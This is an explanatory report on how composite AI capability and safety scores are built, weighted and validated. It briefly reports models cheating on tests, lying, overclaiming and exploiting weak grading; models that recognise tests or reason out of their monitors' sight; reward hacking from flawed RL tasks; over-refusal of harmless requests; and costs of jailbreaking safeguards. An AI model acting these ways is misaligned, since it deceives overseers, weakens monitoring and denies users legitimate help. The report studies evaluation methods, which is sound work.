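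The way developers collect test prompts can favour new models too. Suppose two models each fail on a random 1% of requests. The developer gathers 1,000 requests on which the old model failed and gives them to the new one, which fails on about ten. The new model looks far safer, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI says it expects its older models to do worse on its jailbreak tests because attackers wrote the prompts to defeat them, and it warns that the results do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had no part in Astra's training, to check whether Astra also resists attacks it did not train on.

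Fable 5.2 may have improved more narrowly than its score suggests. On a set of tests for cheating, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But peralice found that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Much of the gain was in how it handled situations that looked like traps.

### A study that could validate a score

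An organisation that already sends everyday tasks to many AI models, such as a company that resells access to them, could run a proper validation study. The builder of the score would first fix its axes, weights and formula and publish a forecast, for instance that models with higher scores will have fewer serious failures per 1,000 agent tasks. "Serious failure" needs a written definition, such as deleting data, spending money or disclosing private information without permission.

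The study needs about 50 models from as many developers as possible, including some that score badly. If only good scorers take part, their scores will be too close together to test whether they predict harm. Each task should go to a model chosen at random so that no model gets easier work. All the models should have the same tools, instructions and safeguards, because otherwise the organisation might supervise the low scorers more closely and prevent the failures the score predicted. The Apgar score has the same problem when doctors save babies who had low scores.

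To avoid real damage, a person would have to approve any action that is hard to undo. A blocked attempt to delete a customer's files would still count as a serious failure.

If serious failures happen about once in 1,000 tasks, each model needs about 50,000 tasks to produce around 50 failures, enough to estimate its failure rate to within about 28%. Fifty models would need 2.5 million tasks, roughly twice the number of conversations Williams and colleagues analysed. Software could flag suspicious cases for reviewers who know neither the model nor its score. The reviewers should also read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged tasks. If they find no serious failures, the rate of missed failures is below about 0.03% by the rule of three, less than a third of the assumed failure rate.

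The score should then beat simpler forecasts, such as those based on each developer's previous failure rate, a general capability score, the best single axis or an equally weighted average of the axes. If the failure rate of a developer's last model predicts the next model's failure rate just as well as the composite does, the composite adds nothing for that purpose. If the score is meant for certification, evaluators should also count how many models above the pass mark failed more often than users can tolerate.

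The test would need to be repeated, because developers would learn what raises the score. A second round with new models and different tasks, perhaps six months later, would show whether the score still predicted failures. Researchers with no stake in the score or the models should do the analysis.

The study would provide little evidence about catastrophes. If none occurred in 2.5 million tasks, the average rate across the models could still be as high as about 1 in 800,000. A model's hidden dangerous tendencies also might not show up in office work.

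Researchers without access to private data could start with a smaller version for chatbots. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to the WildChat conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private records. The public data predicted the real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours closely tied to work as an agent than for the others, so a score for agents would need newer public records that show models using tools.

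## Standard capability scores and what supports them

Composite capability scores have more evidence behind them than composite safety scores, mainly because models that do well on one test of knowledge or reasoning usually do well on others, as Ren and colleagues found. Three well-known scores turn such results into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates an underlying ability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and METR's time horizon converts test results into hours of human work.

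### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models rarely all take the same tests. Older models often have no results on new benchmarks, and developers may publish only some of a new model's results. A plain average would favour whichever model took the easier tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids this by using item response theory (IRT) with whole benchmarks in place of single test items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

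Expected score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the single-item formula with new letters, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is equivalent to an item's discrimination. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

Suppose model P scored 73% on an easy benchmark and model Q scored 38% on a hard one, and neither was tested on the other benchmark. A third model scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's results put the hard benchmark's difficulty 20 points above the easy one's. With the easy benchmark's difficulty at 130, P has a capability of 140 and Q about 145, despite Q's lower score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which presents the research behind the index, compares this method to rating chess players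 and chess puzzles on the same scale.

The slope affects how much a benchmark reveals about a model. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

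ARC-AGI separates AI models near its difficulty much better than the other benchmark does, but it saturates sooner. Nobody has to choose weights for the two, because the statistical model gives more influence to whichever benchmark is more informative about a particular AI model.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a 90% credible interval for each model. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no interval, and the other intervals show the uncertainty in each model's position relative to them.

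The intervals can be wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4), Gemini 3 Flash at 152.9 (149.8 to 156.6) and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). These intervals overlap, so someone who saw only the central scores might be too confident in the ranking.

These intervals also assume that one capability lies behind all the results. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. The cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that the general one leaves out, so the general score doesn't directly measure how well a model can hack.

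Developers can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI says it may overestimate some models' capabilities as a result, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting by developers.

Anthropic has its own version of the index. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the institute's work, says it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the two indices are not directly comparable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives scores on Anthropic's index of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal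 configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which could account for some of the three-point gap.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that also publishes a safety index, chooses its weights openly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which gives a quarter of the total to each of four categories:

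| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carries out tasks from business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
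| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works through a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific tasks through the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts (10%) without making things up (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

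Artificial Analysis says its method emphasises fairness and real-world applicability. It tests all models under the same conditions, and for AA-Briefcase it uses judges from three companies to reduce bias towards any one model family. These are good reasons to trust the individual results, but they don't justify giving knowledge work as much weight as science, or AA-Briefcase three times as much as GDP.pdf. The firm is confident that its index is a more useful summary than any other metric, but comparing the index with some outside outcome would be more persuasive.

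Artificial Analysis has a better basis for the weights in its profession-specific indices. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* says the firm bases these weights on how often each capability appears in a profession's real tasks, using a classification of work activities. For example, the finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge.

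AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which the firm converts to a share of full marks with fixed anchors:

Component score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A rating of 1,000 earns a quarter of the available marks, and another 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the total index. The firm freezes the rating it uses for a model when the model joins the index, so new competitors can't change that model's total. *AA Intelligence Index*, a guide to the score, notes that the published rating can still move, so the visible results may no longer add up to the official total.

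The index also includes a safety check. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets no credit for a task if it violates any guardrail, however much of the task it completes. But the test makes up only 5% of the index, so a model that broke a guardrail in every task would lose at most five points out of 100, which strong coding results could easily offset.

Artificial Analysis has to keep replacing its tests as they become saturated. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once a standard benchmark, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index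 dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered.

The changes since then have been larger. GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, had the largest weight (20%) in the list that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, but it is no longer in the index. Tests that made up 54% of the June weight are gone, and newer or harder versions have replaced the rest. These updates keep the index useful for choosing among current models, but comparing scores from different versions is of little use for measuring progress. Epoch AI's method is better suited to comparisons over long periods, because it links old and new tests through models that took both.

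### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, most of them involving software, and records how long the people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents the results as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. In simplified form, the fitted curve is:

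P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, which is more useful to someone who needs reliable work, is only about 48 minutes.

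The hours in a four-hour horizon measure human effort, and the AI may take only minutes. The score therefore doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for half a day.

The estimates held up fairly well when the tasks changed. METR (2026) enlarged its task set, switched to different testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models. The new estimates were generally within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring, but adding tasks to an existing set is a weaker test than using an independent set.

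A more serious concern is that human time may not be a good measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Fithian's curve also predicted held-out results better. METR's scale therefore has meaningful units, but equal steps on it do not always represent equal progress. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

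*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as web searches, while the long ones often require specialised knowledge of machine learning. A model could therefore extend its time horizon by learning more about machine learning without getting better at long projects in general.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and models a newer index called MCI alongside the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The lengths of these longer tasks are estimates, and timing people on them would be slow and expensive.

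Without longer tasks, researchers would have to extrapolate. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon is about 53 hours if β is 0.8 but 177 hours if β is 0.4, and the results on shorter tasks may not be precise enough to determine which value of β is right.

The update also shows that a single time horizon can hide differences in ability between kinds of task. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were much better at coding, where software can check the answers.

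### Prediction and real work

All three scores depend on results from different tests being correlated. Capability test results are correlated, which supports the scores, although Kearns found that the common factor can look much less dominant on another reasonable scale.

Forecasting is a stricter test than correlation, because forecasts can turn out wrong. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict how well models would do as agents. Some methods predict results directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predict a general measure, such as the main component of performance across benchmarks, then use it to predict results on a particular test. Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods by making forecasts from earlier data and comparing them with known later results. Builders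 of safety scores could use the same procedure.

The capability scores also partly agree with one another. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a sixteenfold increase in time horizon. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores could rise faster than ability at work where success is harder to define. Many of the tests behind both scores have answers that software can check, and developers train models on such problems with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for successful results.

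Even in coding, work that passes a test may not be acceptable in practice. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, but many code changes that passed it would not be merged into those projects, according to a METR note cited in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Artificial Analysis tries to narrow this gap with realistic business tasks, but it uses AI models to grade the work.

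There is good evidence that capability scores show whether models are improving and roughly which ones are ahead. The evidence that they predict how well a model will do a particular job is much weaker, and a buyer who already knows the job would learn more from trying the model on it.

### Pretraining loss and the argument over limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a measure that needs no benchmarks. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text in small pieces called tokens. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.904 means a typical probability of about 40% per token, and 0.732 means about 48%.

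Pachocki thinks better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number and saturates more slowly than a benchmark. It might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before RL, which carries its own risks. Earlier research supports part of this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed similarly on downstream tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data.

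He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which may be close. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. An internal OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

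Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he objected to basing a limit on it, first of all because it leaves out everything a model gains from RL. The table shows the figures from the exchange, as 机器之心 reported them, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

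| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places but differ by 10.5 points in capability. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. A rule that stopped companies at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. These comparisons are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also included other measurements, so the disagreement is partly about which measure should be central.

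The Claude and OpenAI losses in the table cannot be compared. The companies use different test data, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens, but not for the difference in test data.

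Even OpenAI's own trend is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although models improved greatly in that time. He also reports a concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, though he doubts that it is.

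Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for low loss. A company near a limit could, for example, change how it ends pretraining without weakening the finished model. To get a worse capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is a fair point in favour of capability indices, but they would need protection from manipulation too, because a company that ran its own index on mostly private benchmarks could choose ones that kept its score below the limit.

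His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to use more RL on smaller models. Anthropic trains on thousands of RL tasks, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. Kaplan offers preliminary evidence that larger pretrained models turn out better aligned. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together, misalignment scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But four related models are a very small sample, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested.

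OpenAI is concerned that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the models that monitor them to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies. They would need good access, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that evaluators found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

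Kaplan makes the better case because each extra measure covers something that loss misses, and he does not combine them into one number. A low loss could therefore still trigger a warning when the capability index looks ordinary.

### How much carries over to safety

The methods used to build capability scores can also be used for safety scores, but the main evidence supporting capability scores does not apply to safety. Epoch AI's index works because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied do not follow this pattern, because models that refuse harmful requests more often usually refuse harmless ones more often too.

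Applying Epoch AI's formula to those benchmarks would largely hide this conflict. The formula requires every slope to be positive, so a higher score on any benchmark has to mean more of the underlying attribute. With several refusal tests and one test of answering harmless requests, the best fit would probably give the harmless-request test a slope near zero. The index would then measure how readily models refuse, and a system that refused everything could rank first. The credible intervals might still be narrow, because they reflect how precisely the index measures an attribute, not whether it is the right attribute.

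Scores on some safety tests rise together, but often because they track capability. An index built from tests of ethics and truthfulness might look statistically sound and predict results on similar tests, yet add little information beyond the Epoch index.

Builders of safety scores can borrow only some of these techniques. IRT can link old and new tests of the same behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, so that builders can replace a saturated test without restarting the record. Uncertainty intervals can show when two models' scores are too close to rank. Fixed anchors can keep existing scores from changing when a new model is added, and records of real use can supply some of the weights, as they do for the profession indices. These techniques apply within each axis separately and don't determine how to weigh one axis against another, such as refusals against safe actions by an agent.

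## Standard safety suites and company rankings

The best-known safety scores also have to weigh one axis against another, and most of their builders do so by averaging. HELM Safety, AILuminate and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index rate AI models, while the Future of Life Institute's index rates the companies that make them. These scores have far more money and expertise behind them than CORTEX or AIRA-F, but their weights need justifying just as much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, concludes that testing for responsible AI is increasing but "not keeping up with AI advances and deployments".

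### HELM Safety

Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety in 2024 because developers were reporting results on different safety tests, which made their models hard to compare. They ran 24 models on five existing datasets:

| Dataset | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer | 58,492 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, plainly dangerous requests | 100 |
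| HarmBench | Requests for help with harassment, fraud, weapons and other harms | 321 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies | 38,961 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with harmful ones | 450 |

HELM Safety puts the result from each of its five datasets on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the unweighted mean. The datasets were chosen to cover six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination. That is a reason to include them, but not to give each one a fifth of the total. With equal weights, failing one prompt in SimpleSafetyTests can lower a model's score by 0.2 points out of 100, while failing one in XSTest lowers it by at most 0.04.

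The mean also favours cautious models. Apart from BBQ's multiple-choice questions, the only harmless requests are in XSTest. If they make up about half of that dataset, a model that refused them all would lose only about 10 points.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B grade the answers to every test except BBQ, and both are among the 24 models being compared, so they grade their own answers too. Kaiyom and colleagues chose them because other candidates often refused to read harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, failed to grade 27% of one weak model's answers to HarmBench. Averaging the scores of two judges from different companies reduces any favouritism, but using a judge from a company with no model in the comparison would remove it.

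Rankings also depended on how hard the testers tried. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models a second version of HarmBench, with added text designed to defeat their safeguards. Scores fell by 26% on average, and some models fell much further than others:

| Model | Ordinary HarmBench | With the added text | Rank among the nine, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1, 1 |
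| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.91 | 0.63 | 2, 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3, 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.77 | 4, 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.63 | 0.28 | 8, 9 |

A buyer worried about curious teenagers could reasonably use the ordinary scores, but one worried about determined attackers would want the others.

HELM Safety has an advantage over most bespoke scores because Stanford publishes the models' answers to individual items, so outsiders can analyse them. Stewart and colleagues used them to show that most of the suite is saturated and that HarmBench mixes several tendencies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page also lists that dataset as saturated. The lab fitted a statistical model that assumes a single ability to 81 AI models' answers and tested it on results it had held back. In pairs of one pass and one failure, the fitted model rated the pass as more likely about 90% of the time. This is weak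 support for a single ability, since much of the accuracy could come from knowing which prompts are difficult.

Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety covers too few risks in too little depth to show that a model is safe. It can still expose problems. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, two well-regarded models of the time, refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one, which asked for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money.

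### AILuminate's moving reference

MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives chatbots grades rather than numerical scores. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes version 1.0 of AILuminate, which sends a chatbot English prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, defamation and unqualified medical advice. The prompts are written as if by a malicious or vulnerable user with no more than moderate expertise. AI models then decide which responses violate a written standard.

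The grade depends on how a system's share of violating responses compares with that of a reference system. MLCommons builds this reference from the two best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last two columns show the rule applied to two hypothetical reference rates.

| Grade | Rule | If the reference violates 2% of the time | If it violates 1% of the time |
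|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 6% | More than 3% |

A chatbot that violates the standard 2.5% of the time would drop from Good to Fair if the reference improved, even if its own rate stayed the same. MLCommons openly says that a good grade means low risk relative to accessible models available today. Such grades suit someone choosing among current products, but a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are becoming safer would need the raw violation rates, because only the top grade has a fixed limit.

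The overall grade counts every violating response equally, so bad financial advice counts as much as help with a weapon. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which lets readers find a serious weakness that doesn't show in the overall grade. The test doesn't penalize refusing harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything could earn a grade of Excellent.

MLCommons warns of "substantial uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, errors by the grading models and variation in a chatbot's answers to the same prompt. Broad grades are a sensible response, although a system close to a boundary could still get either grade by chance. Of the 15 systems in the published results, all from 2024, four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

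Two of these results came from adding a filter. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were graded Fair on their own and Good when a moderation tool checked their output. The Good grades therefore apply to the model and filter together, and a company that uses either model without the filter shouldn't rely on them.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its safety index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. Four of its five evaluations are based on public tests (OR-Bench, FORTRESS, Iris Safety and CyberSecEval). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own test of whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The total score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. The firm includes harmless requests so that a model can't score well by refusing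 everything, and it gives refusals more weight because of how serious the harms are.

Both reasons are good, but they don't determine a specific weight, and the choice of weight matters. *FORTRESS* (2025), the source of one of the five evaluations, reports risk and over-refusal as two separate scores. The table shows each score subtracted from 100, so that higher is better, and three ways of combining the results. The weights are illustrative and are not the ones Artificial Analysis uses.

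| Model | Avoiding harm | Answering harmless requests | Equal weights | Avoiding harm counts double | Avoiding harm counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.3 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 98.6 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.0 | 99.9 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 41.4 |

Claude overtakes o1 once avoiding harm has more than about 69% of the weight. The other two models stay in third and fourth place under all three sets of weights, and they fall further behind the leaders as that weight increases. A refusal-weighted mean is therefore reasonable for telling strong models from weak ones, but the exact weight can decide which model ranks first.

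Artificial Analysis and its partners listed enterprise risks in five areas, but the index covers examples from only two: offensive hacking in cybersecurity, and self-harm, child safety and weapons in content. This first version leaves out bias, manipulation, privacy and malicious tool calls, where an agent does something harmful through the software it controls. The invented system A misbehaves in four out of five agent tasks, but it would beat B and C under any weighting of the two rates because it is the best at both.

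Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the companies' own services but runs open-weight models locally without any safety filters. This setup is realistic for judging misuse, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a bank that plans to run an open model behind a filter would underestimate its safety from these tests, as the two Mistral results from AILuminate suggest.

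Some of the partners have an interest in the results. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks, and NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models. Scale AI, another partner, created FORTRESS. On the day of the launch, Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) described how the company had trained Nemotron further to make it safer in four of the listed risk areas. A safety index should encourage training models to avoid known risks, but a high score for Nemotron would be less convincing than the same score for a model whose trainers had no part in choosing or writing the tests. The firm's own adversarial evaluation is a useful check on such a score.

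Artificial Analysis also plots the safety index and the refusal rate against its intelligence index. Every safety score should come with such a chart, because it lets readers judge whether the score adds anything to a capability ranking.

### The price of defeating safeguards

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, avoids weights by measuring the strength of safeguards in dollars. It estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

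| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 |

Dollars have a true zero and equal steps, so scores in dollars can be compared as ratios. For example, Claude's safeguards cost more than 240 times as much to defeat as Grok's. Few other safety scores allow such a comparison. Readers who have never heard of the benchmark can also understand a dollar figure, and a security team can compare it with an attacker's plausible budget.

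The figures for the two strongest models are lower limits, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either, and their true costs could differ widely. The costs also assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The cost of an attack also doesn't measure how much harm would follow, which depends on the model's knowledge and on how many people want to misuse it.

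### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Ratings of companies have to rely on documents and judgment much more than ratings of models do. The Future of Life Institute's total is a plain average of six domain grades, which rest on its reviewers' own judgment. These are the results for July 2026:

| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
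|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
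| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points to 2.28, and its grade on the institute's scorecard dropped from C+ to C, although the text of the same document calls the 2.28 a C+. A C+ is worth 2.3 grade points. The overall grades fit a rule of rounding down, which would also explain why Anthropic has a C+ although its 2.66 is closer to a B−. Rounding to the nearest grade would have kept OpenAI at C+.

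A few slightly higher grades could have reversed the drop. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, there would be 42 grades, and raising one by a single step (usually 0.3 points) would raise the total by about 0.007. Three such changes would have restored the C+. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so even fewer might have been enough. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank but prevents readers from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed.

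The domain grades are a better guide to changes over time than the total. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) added two indicators, both in the current harms domain, which grew from seven to nine. The other domains are easier to compare between editions.

Equal weights often give domains unequal influence, as they do here. Existential safety grades run only from F to D+, so they can separate two companies' totals by at most about 0.2 points. Governance grades run from F to B and can separate them by 0.5. In this edition, a company's plans for preventing catastrophe therefore do less to determine the ranking than its whistleblowing policy does.

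The grades also allow a rough check of whether the domains measure the same thing. When the grades are converted to grade points, the five domains other than current harms have an average correlation of 0.92 with one another across the nine companies, but only 0.72 with current harms. Current harms relies most on how models behave in tests and what has gone wrong in use, while the other domains depend more on what a company publishes and promises. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C− for current harms but fail on risk assessment.

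One explanation for the high correlations is that careful companies are careful about everything. The correlations could also arise because large American companies publish more of everything, or because a reviewer's general opinion of a company affects every grade. Nine companies are too few to show which explanation is right, but the pattern is a reason to read the current harms grade separately.

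The institute's list of limitations supports the second explanation. Companies control what they disclose, so the institute finds it hard to tell poor safety work from poor publicity. It cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official statements are true. It leaves out some important matters, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing information. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

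Some indicators reflect the institute's own views on policy. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who rejects that call but wants to know how well a company tests its models would do better to read the domain grades than the total.

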